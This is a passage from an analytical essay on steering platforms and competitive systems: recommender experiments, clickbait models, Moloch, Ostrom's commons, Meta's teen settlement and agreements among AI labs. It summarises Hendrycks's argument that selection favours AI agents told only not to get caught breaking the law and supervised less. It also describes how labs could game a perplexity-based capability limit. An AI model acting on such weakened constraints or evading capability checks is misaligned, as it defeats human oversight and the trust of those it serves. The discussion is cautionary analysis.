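In the field experiments on feeds, no author lost enough readers to have a reason to write differently. But a platform that changes its rule for everyone has to expect authors to change what they post and users to change what they click. Its recommendation algorithm will change too, because it keeps retraining on what people do. The fourth premise of the argument for steering is that these changes do not undo the new rule's effect.

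### Sleep reminders that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms showed users friendly videos from 28 celebrities, most under thirty seconds long, telling them it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that people who were more likely to receive these reminders stayed up longer.

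The platform ranks videos for each user by a score that combines predictions of how long they will watch and whether they will like or share the video. From 29 April to 6 May, it added a small bonus to the reminders' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in the user's feed, so it affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day's feed. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group.

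Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from each group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and overall use was 2.18% higher, or roughly two minutes a day for a typical user. After the campaign, overall use stayed 0.8% to 1% higher for about six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the increase. People who never opened the app at night, and so could not trigger the bonus, used the app no more than their counterparts in the control group. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not cover, also did not change.

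Luo and colleagues also estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. This probably exaggerates the change in their habits, because the percentage is relative to average late-night use among all users who saw no reminder, and about a third of the sample never opened the app at night.

### What the recommender may have learned

The proposed explanation starts with an inaccurate estimate. Suppose the algorithm estimates that a user would watch 10% of the celebrity videos it shows, when the user would really watch 50%. Because the estimate is low, the algorithm rarely shows these videos and collects too little evidence to correct the error. Luo and colleagues call this an inaction zone.

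The bonus then puts a celebrity video in the user's feed at 2 a.m., and the user watches it to the end. At its next update, the algorithm raises its estimate of the user's interest in celebrities and starts recommending more celebrity videos, along with other material that celebrity fans tend to watch. The new estimate remains after the campaign and its bonus end.

The feeds changed in roughly this way. In the campaign week, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% relative to its previous level, anime by 2.2% and celebrity entertainment by 1.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.5%. Categories that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the campaign tended to gain most. All five changes also appeared in the following eight weeks, although the increase for celebrity entertainment was smaller.

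After the reminders, users became more likely to watch almost every kind of video the feed offered them, with no clear link to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for celebrity-related videos. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had become better at choosing videos within each category. They cannot rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the platform in general, though the lack of any effect on live streams counts against this.

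The increase in viewing is well established, but the explanation is less secure. Celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.06%, and games from 3.92% to about 4.07%. Such small shifts can hardly account for 15% more late-night viewing, so the explanation relies mostly on better choices within categories, which the researchers infer but do not observe. It is also surprising that the algorithm could learn so much about a person from one extra video. Luo and colleagues predicted the largest effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity material. The estimates matched that prediction, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. A campaign with unknown presenters would help show whether the celebrities mattered.

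If the explanation is right, the campaign failed because it did not change the algorithm's objective. The platform changed the scores of a few videos for a week, but the algorithm kept searching for videos people would watch, and the campaign gave it better information for finding them.

### Creators who choose between quality and tricks

Authors may respond more slowly than an algorithm, but they can invent new kinds of post. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who each make one post and decide how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks, such as a misleading headline. Both increase engagement, and tricks do so more cheaply. The platform shows a viewer the most engaging post that the viewer would not reject, and that post's creator earns 1. In a simple version:

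engagement = quality + tricks

cost to the creator = quality + c × tricks

value to the viewer = 1 + quality − tricks

Here c is the effort that tricks take relative to quality, and it is below 1. A post made with no effort is worth 1 to the viewer, who leaves if a post's value falls below zero.

A creator who wants more engagement starts with tricks because they take less effort than quality. Once the tricks have used up the viewer's goodwill, the creator has to match each further trick with an equal amount of quality to keep the viewer from leaving. The most competitive posts therefore contain a lot of both, such as a carefully researched article under a clickbait headline.

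This leads to a surprising result when a platform makes tricks take more effort, for example by keeping its ranking formula secret. The table gives the equilibrium for two creators, calculated from the equations above.

| Cost of tricks relative to quality | Average quality of the post watched | Average value to the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
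| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

Quality falls because creators compete on engagement and have to put effort into tricks before improving quality becomes worthwhile. If tricks took no effort, creators would put all their effort into quality. Immorlica and colleagues prove that this decline in quality occurs whenever all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks. They suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, which would save creators the effort of working out how to game them.

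The last column is a reason for caution about that advice. In this example, viewers are slightly better off when tricks take more effort, because more posts leave some of their goodwill intact. They would do better still if the platform picked posts at random, because creators would then bother with neither quality nor tricks and every post would be worth 1. Ranking by quality would give viewers 1.67, but the platform would need a way to measure quality.

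Ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement. Immorlica and colleagues prove this for a case where many groups of viewers differ in how many tricks they tolerate. Each creator targets one group, and a small group offers too little reward to justify much investment. When all viewers are alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking, so a platform would need to know how varied its audience is to choose between them.

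The evidence for the model is limited. Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 Twitter users rated tweets from their own feeds. The researchers used likes as a measure of quality and the author's apparent anger as a measure of tricks. Angrier tweets had more likes, as the model predicts, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. People may also like a tweet because it is angry, which would make likes a poor measure of quality.

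Another study suggests that tricks may not increase engagement at all. In *The clickbait paradox* (November 2026), Vijaykumar showed 203 adults a series of mock posts, and they said they were less likely to like, comment on or share the ones written as clickbait. But the study relied on self-reports and did not measure clicks, which are what a misleading headline mainly attracts.

### Creators who expect the platform to learn slowly

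A platform's method of learning can also weaken creators' incentives. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) studies creators who post repeatedly. The platform must choose whom to recommend before users have reacted to the latest posts, so it relies on each creator's record. It learns from that record with a standard no-regret algorithm. The designer in the stag hunt was trying to steer learners of this kind, whereas here the platform is both designer and learner, and creators respond to how it learns.

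Such algorithms usually learn more slowly over time, which makes sense when the options do not react. But if one good post barely changes a creator's chance of future recommendations, there is little reason to make it. In simplified form, a creator's effort in equilibrium is at most

(learning rate × d / (1 − d))^(1/(k − 1))

where d is the value of the next round relative to this one and k determines how steeply costs rise with effort. Effort is on a scale where 1 costs as much as a recommendation earns. If d is 0.9 and k is 2, effort is at most nine times the learning rate. With a learning rate of one over the square root of the number of rounds, the limit is 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million.

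Hu and colleagues' remedy is to permanently stop recommending any creator whose work falls below a set standard. Suppose ten creators share the recommendations equally. Even if only one round remains after this one, staying eligible for it is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An effort of 0.3 reduces a creator's payoff by 0.3² = 0.09, so creators will meet a standard just below 0.3. They keep doing so until the last round, when they have no future recommendations to lose. If the standard is too high, they may prefer to be lazy and accept exclusion.

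With 1,000 creators, the highest workable standard falls to 0.03, because each creator can expect only a thousandth of the recommendations. A second algorithm avoids this by giving each creator a separate standard and a separate audience. Creators then compete less for the same viewers, so each gets a larger reward and puts in more effort.

This filter has the same weakness as the threshold for research grants, because the platform has to know the quality of every post, including those it did not recommend. If it estimated quality with some error, it would eventually ban careful creators permanently too. Hu and colleagues also assume that creators plan all their posts at the start, so no creator in the model tests the limits of the rule and adjusts.

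### Facebook's 2018 change and the supply of posts

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to encourage what it called meaningful social interactions. *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing* (Mosseri, 2018) described the aim as making the feed "more about connecting with people and less about consuming media in isolation". Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, also told users in *News Feed FYI* to expect less public content, including news, video and posts from brands. *Everything to Know About Facebook's Big News Feed Change* (Vanian, 2018) reported that users would instead see more of their friends' holiday videos and relatives' graduation photos.

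Facebook was publicly prepared to give up some engagement for a better objective. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, expected people to spend less time on Facebook after the change, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends over brands*. He thought the remaining time would be more valuable, which would be good for the business in the long run.

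An algorithm cannot measure whether an interaction is meaningful. Facebook said it would favour posts that "spark conversations", but bitter arguments also produce long conversations. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from leaked internal documents that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties turning towards outrage to gain reach. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the ranking change had raised the negative share of its posts from about half to 80%.

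This is an example of Goodhart's law in which authors adapted their behaviour. The party's figure is its own estimate, and parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. There was also no comparison group of authors still under the old rule. Still, the story is hard to dismiss, because the parties were describing a change in their own behaviour that reflected poorly on them.

Clementson argues that researchers tend to miss this kind of effect because they study how a feed changes its reader. If ranking gradually changes what authors post, everyone's feed gets worse, including the control group's. That would explain how the 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram could find no change in political attitudes even if engagement ranking was doing harm. Kevin Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, goes further, arguing that audience feedback to producers is by far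 the largest effect of social media.

Researchers have measured only parts of this. On the simulated platform mentioned earlier, engagement ranking made people more willing to post moralised political content. But the largest relevant study of real authors, Ramaswamy and Bailey's *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates’ Issue Agendas on Twitter?* (2026), suggests otherwise. It examined more than 3.4 million tweets by American candidates in the 2020 and 2022 elections. Tweets about divisive issues such as guns, abortion and impeachment drew much more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Yet candidates mostly discussed the issues voters cared about, and those who gained most from divisive topics were no more likely to raise them.

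This may be partly because the extra engagement shrinks as a candidate posts more on a divisive issue. Candidates also have to win votes, unlike most people who post. The study is about topics, so it doesn't show whether candidates discuss health care more angrily than they used to. It is still good evidence that rewarding a kind of post does not always produce more of it. I would guess that people whose income depends on views respond more strongly, but this has yet to be measured.

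### Users who adapt to the algorithm

Users also change their behaviour when they know a system is judging them. Strategic classification is the study of how people alter what a classifier can observe about them to get a better result. Suppose a platform gives extra reach to accounts that score at least 50 on a test of reliability. The extra reach is worth $10 to each account, and faking a point costs $1. Every account with a true score from 40 up to 50 will then fake the points it needs to reach 50.

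A platform that expects this can raise the bar to 60. Only accounts with true scores above 50 will find it worthwhile to reach 60, so the platform admits the accounts it originally wanted. But a reliable account with a true score of 52 now has to fake eight points to get in. The correction also works only if faking points is equally hard for every account. An account that can fake points twice as easily gets in with a true score just above 40.

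Keeping the test secret may not help. Immorlica and colleagues cite a finding by Ghalme and others that a public rule gives the most accurate decisions, because a designer who hides the rule can't predict how people will respond to it.

People can also use likes strategically to get better recommendations on a feed. Somebody with an obscure hobby may like every video about it, including dull ones, so that the algorithm keeps showing videos on that topic. The likes then no longer show which videos the person enjoyed, but they still give some information about what the person wants from the feed.

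Some people also try to change what others see. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Users have also organised campaigns. For example, some readers on TikTok promote authors from marginalised groups because they believe the algorithm suppresses those authors.

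Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such campaigns can work. Many recommenders predict a person's tastes from those of similar people. To do this with incomplete data, they reduce everyone's behaviour to a few common patterns and ignore the weaker ones. If most users like popular books and a small group likes niche ones, the recommender may ignore the small group's pattern and show its members popular books they don't want.

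Users from the majority can correct this by rating a niche book more highly than they value it. They have to inflate the rating enough for the algorithm to detect the pattern, but not so much that it classifies them as niche readers and makes their own recommendations worse. If they get the amount right, the niche readers benefit and nobody is worse off. The platform also benefits if it profits from engagement, because these users interact with more items.

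Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where readers record and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, then retrained it as if a campaign had taken place. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the simulated campaign included 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books, far more than a real campaign could recruit.

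A group could use the same technique to promote propaganda or bury a rival's work, and with bots it wouldn't need to recruit anyone. A bridging ranking that relies on approval from both political sides might be a tempting target, because a group could get its posts shown to more people by having some members pose as opponents.

### Designing for the response

A designer can plan for adaptation, as the raised bar and the exclusion rule do, and both work within their models. But they require the designer to know who will respond and how hard responding will be for them, which is hardest to know for responses that nobody has seen before. The sleep campaign's designers, for example, would have had to foresee that a celebrity asking people to leave might make them want to stay.

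Longer trials help reveal responses that a designer has not foreseen. Luo and colleagues recommend following an intervention for long enough to see how both people and the algorithm respond. A test that ended with their campaign would have detected the rise in late-night use but not its persistence. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, which is better, but even a long trial won't show how authors would respond to a new rule if almost all of each author's readers are still under the old one. Long trials may also underestimate the effect when both groups share an algorithm, because what it learns from one group can gradually change the other group's recommendations.

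A third approach treats the platform as a system under feedback control, in which the designer keeps measuring the outcome and adjusting the rule. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, show why a single correction may not last. In their example, each user has an opinion between 0 and 1, and each recommendation moves it:

new opinion = (1 − a) × old opinion + a × position of the recommended post

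The recommender shows posts at position 1 to users above 0.5 and posts at position 0 to everyone else, because people engage with what they agree with. Suppose a is 0.1 and two users start at 0.45 and 0.55. After ten rounds they are at 0.16 and 0.84. If a campaign returned them to their starting positions, another ten rounds would separate them by the same amount again.

A lasting change to the rule does better. If a fifth of recommendations are random, the two users drift on average towards 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0 and 1. But random posts are less engaging, and in De Pasquale and colleagues' simulations more randomness reduced both polarisation and engagement. They think a platform could get a better trade-off by looking for posts that offer a different viewpoint but otherwise suit the user's tastes. Their example leaves out people who engage with posts that enrage them, as they acknowledge,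 so the numbers are only an illustration.

Randomness may have a further drawback once creators respond. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models creators who choose what to make. Suppose two creators serve 60 users who care only about cooking and 40 who care only about chess. If the platform matches each user with the creator who suits them best, two cooking creators would get 30 engaged viewers each, so one would gain by switching to chess, which would bring 40. If the platform picks a creator at random for each user, cooking brings 30 engaged viewers and chess only 20, so both creators choose cooking and the chess fans get nothing they care about.

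In Acharya and colleagues' experiments, which included data on films, music and clothing, more random recommendations likewise led creators to make more similar content. A platform that randomised its feed to give readers more variety could therefore end up with less variety to offer. To detect this, the platform would have to monitor what creators make as well as what readers see.

Feedback control also requires an outcome measure separate from engagement and a way to act on the cause of the problem. In the sleep campaign, late-night use was such a measure, and daily readings could have shown the rise within the week. Late-night use stayed higher for at least eight weeks after the bonus ended, so switching off the bonus would not have been enough. The platform would also have had to deal with what its algorithm had learned, for instance by leaving the campaign's data out of training or counting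 viewing at 3 a.m. against a video's score.

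## Whether competition lets a designer keep a better rule

The fifth premise of the argument for steering is that the designer can keep the new rule in place. Designers are often under selection themselves. Platforms compete for users and politicians for votes, so a designer who gives up an advantage for a better outcome may lose out to a competitor who doesn't. Stock exchanges, for example, have a financial reason to avoid batch auctions even if investors would benefit from them. Pessimists think competition will eventually remove any rule that puts its designer at a disadvantage.

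### A thousand fish farms

The best-known statement of this view is *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for competition that leads people to give up things they value. One competitor gains an advantage by sacrificing something, such as leisure or clean water, and the others copy this or drop out. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but worse off.

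One of Alexander's examples, retold in a rebuttal on the blog Nintil, is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms install one, each earns $700. If one farm then disconnects its filter, it earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and disconnect theirs too, one after another.

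| Farms with filters | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 301 | $1 | $301 |
| 400 | $100 | $400 |
| 999 | $699 | $999 |
| 1,000 | $700 | – |

Any pact of more than 300 farms leaves its members better off than having no pact, but farms outside it do better still. If the pact takes effect only when all 1,000 farms sign, a farm that refuses earns nothing instead of $999, so it has a reason to sign. However, a single refusal then blocks the whole pact, and each farm is still tempted to cheat after signing.

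Alexander argues that the institutions that might impose a better rule can fall into the same traps. Governments, companies and schools can change other people's incentives, but they consist of people who compete for jobs and status. He gives four reasons why life is better than this argument suggests: people have resources to spare, there are physical limits to what they can sacrifice, businesses and politicians compete partly by giving people what they want, and people sometimes coordinate. He worries that technology will weaken several of these protections, and he hopes for a "Gardener", probably an AI system that cares about human values and is powerful enough to suppress competition.

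### Why cooperators dwindle from any mixed start

The evolutionary prisoner's dilemma is one way to make Alexander's argument precise. Members of a large population meet in random pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. The table shows what a member earns per meeting, using illustrative numbers.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

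If x is the share of cooperators, the average earnings are

cooperator: 3x

defector: 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

The defector earns 1 + x more, whatever x is. If each type multiplies in proportion to its earnings, the cooperators' share therefore shrinks from any mixed start. When they begin at 90%, their share falls to 84% after one round, 48% after four and less than 1% after eight. Average earnings fall from 2.89 to about 1. A population of only cooperators would stay that way, but a single defector would start the decline.

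Cooperation is harder to sustain in this version than in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where two generous people can decide to cooperate. Here, generous people earn less and become rare. A campaign that persuaded more people to cooperate would raise x only temporarily, because it wouldn't change the payoffs, just as the careful share of the feed fell after a temporary bonus ended.

### AI developers and a power without rivals

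*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies similar reasoning to AI developers and the systems they build. Companies save money when they give AI systems more work and supervise them less. A company may stop checking a system that has run for months without needing correction, and rivals that keep checking then have higher costs.

Hendrycks expects the most successful systems to be those with weaker constraints. An AI agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option available to an agent told never to break the law, plus some others. It may seldom use the extra options, but it does better when they help. Other companies then copy it, so even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic ones outcompete them. Selection could also be very fast, because AI systems may go through many generations within one human generation.

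Hendrycks presents this scenario as hypothetical. The point about constraints also depends on enforcement, because extra options help only if using them brings a net gain on average. A company whose agent breaks the law risks fines and lost customers, and may prefer an agent it can trust. If people rarely detect violations, the less constrained agent has the advantage. Hendrycks does not regard the outcome as inevitable, and proposes working on agents' motivations, limits on their actions and institutions that encourage cooperation.

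In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which activities that make life worthwhile, such as art and play, no longer help anyone compete. Beings who skip them grow faster and eventually replace everybody else. A designer could prevent this by changing what evolution rewards, for instance by taxing the most aggressive competitors and subsidising the rest. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that did not. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy is a global policy, which would need a "singleton", a single top-level authority with no rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a dictatorship.

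The pessimists' case therefore has three premises:

1. Better rules put the designers who adopt them at a disadvantage.
2. Competition is strong and fast enough to remove designers who accept a disadvantage.
3. Only a single power over all the competitors could change what wins.

### Payoffs that people can change

The prisoner's dilemma above has one payoff table for everyone. Real payoffs differ between settings, and people can change them locally. If somebody pays cooperators an extra 1.5 per meeting, cooperators earn more than defectors as long as they are less than half the population, so the population settles at half cooperators and half defectors. If the payment is above 2, cooperators take over the whole population.

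Repeated meetings can change the payoffs without an outside payment. Suppose each pair meets ten times, and cooperators stop cooperating once the other side has defected. Two cooperators then earn 30 each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns 9 and the defector earns 14. Cooperators increase their share of the population once they make up more than about 6% of it. According to Nintil, most real dilemmas are repeated, and most people also care at least a little about others.

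According to this reply, changing what wins doesn't require a single power. A pessimist can answer that the local settings also compete with each other, so a country that rewards cooperation may lose business to one that doesn't. Nintil cites research that found no such race to the bottom in pollution control, but acknowledges some evidence of one in labour regulation. How much countries undercut each other seems to depend on the rule, which counts against the claim that they always do.

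### When cooperation wins

Alexander suggested another reply a year after the Moloch essay, in *The Goddess of Everything Else* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). In this fable, one goddess orders all living things to kill, consume, multiply and conquer. A second goddess can't cancel the order, so she shows them that they can carry it out better together. Single cells join to form bodies, animals form packs and people build cities. Those who cooperate spread further than those who don't, so in the fable better rules don't put those who adopt them at a disadvantage.

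Even with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can lose share within every group and still gain share of the total population. In one small calculation, two groups of 100 start with 90% and 10% cooperators, and members meet only within their own group. After one round, the cooperators' share has fallen to 84% in the first group and 2% in the second. But the first group has grown so much faster that the cooperators' share of the total population has risen from 50% to 59%.

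The gain doesn't last if nothing else changes. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 64% after two rounds and drops below half after four, because defectors keep multiplying inside the successful group. To preserve the gain, that group has to keep defectors out or remove their advantage. The fable includes the same danger, since some cells become tumours and lions hang back during the hunt but still eat.

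The Match is a better example of cooperation surviving competition than a fable, which can't show that cooperation usually wins. Hospitals and new doctors stay in the Match mainly because they have little to gain from private deals. A better feed doesn't always lose business either, as YouTube's watch time rose slightly when it demoted tabloid material. But such rules can't be counted on everywhere, and platforms would have less need of a designer if careful rules were always profitable.

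### Selection that takes centuries

Even a rule that puts its followers at a disadvantage can last a long time if selection is weak. Suppose 90% of companies follow a rule, and the rest gain 1% in size relative to them each year. It takes about 440 years for the followers' share to fall to 10%. If the others gain 10% a year, it takes 46 years, and if they gain 50%, it takes 11. Over centuries, wars, inventions and luck would matter far more than the 1%.

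According to this reply, competition is too weak or too slow to remove every designer who accepts a disadvantage. This is consistent with Alchian's argument that a firm only has to make a profit and do better than its actual competitors. A profitable company can spend some of its surplus on other things its owners care about. Nintil similarly objects that the Moloch essay describes something close to perfect competition, which is rare.

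The reply gets weaker as generations get shorter. If the same 1% advantage applied to software that developers replaced every day, the 440 generations would take less than 15 months. Hendrycks's concern about speed is therefore serious, and a designer cannot assume that a rule that lasted for decades among companies would last as long among AI agents.

### Rules without a ruler

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water for generations without ruining them, often with neither a central ruler nor private ownership. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade people to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Cows are easy to count, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money.

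Ostrom found that lasting arrangements shared several features. People knew who had the right to use the resource, and those users could help change the rules. Monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and users had a cheap way to settle disputes. Groups without such arrangements, including some Turkish fishing communities, often failed to protect their common resources.

The fish farmers could try the same approach. A farm gains $299 a month by disconnecting its filter. If an inspector catches a tenth of the polluters each month, a fine of more than $2,990 makes disconnecting unprofitable. If the inspections cost each farm $10 a month, everyone still earns $690 a month.

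Ostrom's cases of real, lasting institutions show that changing what competition rewards does not require a single controlling power. But her villagers could watch one another and keep outsiders off the pasture. A platform cannot stop a new app from opening in another country, and a company's ranking formula is harder to inspect than a villager's herd.

Agreements also require competitors who want the result. In a 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that the Moloch essay does not adequately distinguish two problems. In an arms race, both sides may prefer smaller arsenals, so a credible agreement would help both. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases. The harder problem is a competitor whose values give it an advantage. Carlsmith's example is "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and so would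 gain nothing they want from an agreement to slow down.

The alternative is to prevent locusts from arising or becoming powerful, which could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Carlsmith still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of such control. The talk is about the very distant future, but the distinction is useful for ordinary regulation. Two platforms that both regret promoting outrage could agree to stop, but if one cares only about growth, somebody has to compel it.

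### Time limits for teenagers

American states compelled Meta to change its apps. They sued the company in 2023, alleging that it designed the apps in ways that drive compulsive use by young people. Meta denied the allegations but settled in August 2026, about a week into the trial. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), a default limit will cut off users under 18 after two hours a day, and a night block will run from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta will also hide like counts from these users.

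Some terms of Meta's agreement with the states depend on its rivals. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all become subject to equivalent limits, Meta must cut teens' daily limit to one hour per app and extend the night block to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. It would then owe the states about $5 billion on top of the guaranteed $12.2 billion, provided its most profitable rivals pay at least that much.

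Meta wrote "We cannot do it alone" in its *Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube to Join Us in Supporting Teens* (2026). Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, argued that the plan would work only if all of Meta's peers joined, because teenagers move easily between dozens of apps. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) reported that the rivals did not respond to requests for comment. Platformer, a technology newsletter, called the arrangement a "game of prisoner's dilemma" that Meta was trying to pass off as moral leadership.

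Meta has commercial reasons to want its rivals bound. The extra $5 billion comes to about $500 million a year, while Meta's advertising revenue was $59 billion in one quarter of 2026. If the two-hour limit sends many teenagers to TikTok, Meta might well be willing to pay the extra money to have the same limit apply there.

The settlement's condition resembles the fish farmers' all-or-nothing pact, but it puts much less pressure on other companies. A farm that refuses to sign destroys the pact and loses its share of the benefit. If TikTok refuses, Meta's two-hour limit still applies for five years, and TikTok may gain some of the teenagers who reach the limit.

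The pressure on rivals has to come from courts and legislatures instead. An expert quoted by Scientific American thinks TikTok and YouTube have "every incentive" to join rather than face lawsuits from the states. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury had already found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about harm to a young user and awarded $6 million. The states now have another reason to pursue the rivals, because they receive the extra $5 billion only if every rival is covered.

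But the settlement also gives the states a reason not to concede too much. If a state later accepts easier terms from a rival on age checks, time limits or accountability, it must ease Meta's terms to match. A rival that negotiates well could weaken the rule for everyone in that state.

Even where the rule stays in force, Meta can adapt to it. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two-hour limit, which gives Meta an incentive to steer teenagers towards long videos. The settlement bans some obvious workarounds, such as suggesting a long video when the limit takes effect, and appoints an independent auditor. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director turned whistleblower, still thinks the settlement measures the wrong thing. He told Tech Policy Press, in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that somebody independent must measure the harm young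 people experience.

The pessimists are right that Meta accepted these limits only under legal pressure and immediately worried about competitors. But 51 attorneys general, from states, territories and the District of Columbia, changed its incentives without anything like a world government. We don't yet know whether the change will last. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the time limits, and if its rivals stay out, it can drop the limits about five years later.

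### European rules and feeds that people choose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires every very large platform to offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. If officials enforce the law, complying doesn't put a platform at a disadvantage to its large competitors, because they must comply too.

Enforcement has been slow. The rules for the largest platforms took effect in 2023. In April 2026, the European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram. In July it issued more preliminary findings, this time on addictive design, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. Preliminary findings are accusations that a company can answer before the Commission decides.

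The maximum fine is 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or roughly $14 billion on Meta's current advertising revenue alone. That should outweigh the gain from most forbidden designs, but a large fine has little effect if companies expect it to take years to arrive. PPC Land notes that an American settlement has addressed three of the four features for teenagers in the participating states, on terms that Meta negotiated.

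Requiring platforms to offer another feed also differs from changing the default one. Bluesky gives people more choice of feeds than most platforms do, with MySky as one example. A person who wants a calmer feed can get it without leaving, so the platform does not have to choose between calm users and outraged ones. Feeds then compete for users, who in effect become the designers by choosing among them.

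The effect on authors depends on how many readers switch. In the earlier example, each careful post prompted two new posts and each outraged post prompted three. Suppose some readers move to a feed that shows only careful posts, and that each careful post would prompt three new ones if everyone used it. If a quarter of readers move, careful and outraged posts both prompt 2.25 new posts on average, and the share of posts that are careful stops falling. If fewer move, that share keeps falling, even for authors whose readers have all switched, because outraged posts still spread faster elsewhere.

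An author with only careful readers might ignore what spreads elsewhere, and would then be outside the competition, but most authors write for a mixed audience. In the X experiment, only about a quarter of participants had chosen the chronological feed over the default. The participants were active users who had agreed to take part in a study, and a chronological feed does not remove outrage, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would choose a calmer feed. It does suggest that the default will usually reach most readers.

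Meta's settlement should provide better evidence. Meta must offer teenagers a chronological feed of accounts they follow. Within ten days of identifying a new teen account, it must ask whether the teenager wants this feed. It must repeat the question every 90 days unless the teenager turns off the reminders, and it may not favour either answer. Parents who supervise an account can choose this feed themselves. If few teenagers choose it even when asked neutrally, user choice will probably be too weak to change what authors write.

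### Limits between AI labs

Competitors can also try to bind one another to a rule. For example, AI labs could agree not to build systems above a certain capability level until they can show that their safeguards are adequate.

Labs would need an agreement to stop, by Hendrycks's argument, because a lab that stopped alone could lose customers and researchers to the others. Whether the agreement would hold depends on what the labs want. If each would rather stop together than race ahead while the others stop, they are in a stag hunt, and each mainly needs assurance that the others will stop. If each would secretly prefer to race ahead alone, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement needs penalties. Public support for a limit would not show which game they are in, because a lab that planned to cheat could also express support.

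Both kinds of agreement require a way to tell who is keeping to the limit. One simple candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). It takes little compute to calculate and gives labs a single number to compare.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer can improve a model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful results, without making it better at predicting text.

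A limit on perplexity would therefore create the reverse of the problem with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, by drawing effort away from what the score measures. A lab that had reached the limit could stop improving text prediction and use other methods to make its model better at planning or programming. The model's capabilities would keep growing while its perplexity hardly changed, so closer compliance with the agreement's literal terms would make perplexity a worse measure of capability.

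The labs have one advantage over the fish farmers, because few companies can build the most capable systems, and a small group can watch each other more closely. But a lab outside the agreement could catch up while the members waited, so the members would need to bring it in or persuade governments to bind it. They would also need a better measure. Outside auditors could make gaming harder by combining several tests and changing them often, but the labs would have to give those auditors access to unreleased models.

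## Steering AI systems through training and the rules agents work under

An AI developer has little control over its rivals, but it runs its own selection process when it trains a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and keeps the adjustments that raise a score. Behaviour that scores well persists whether or not the developer wanted it.

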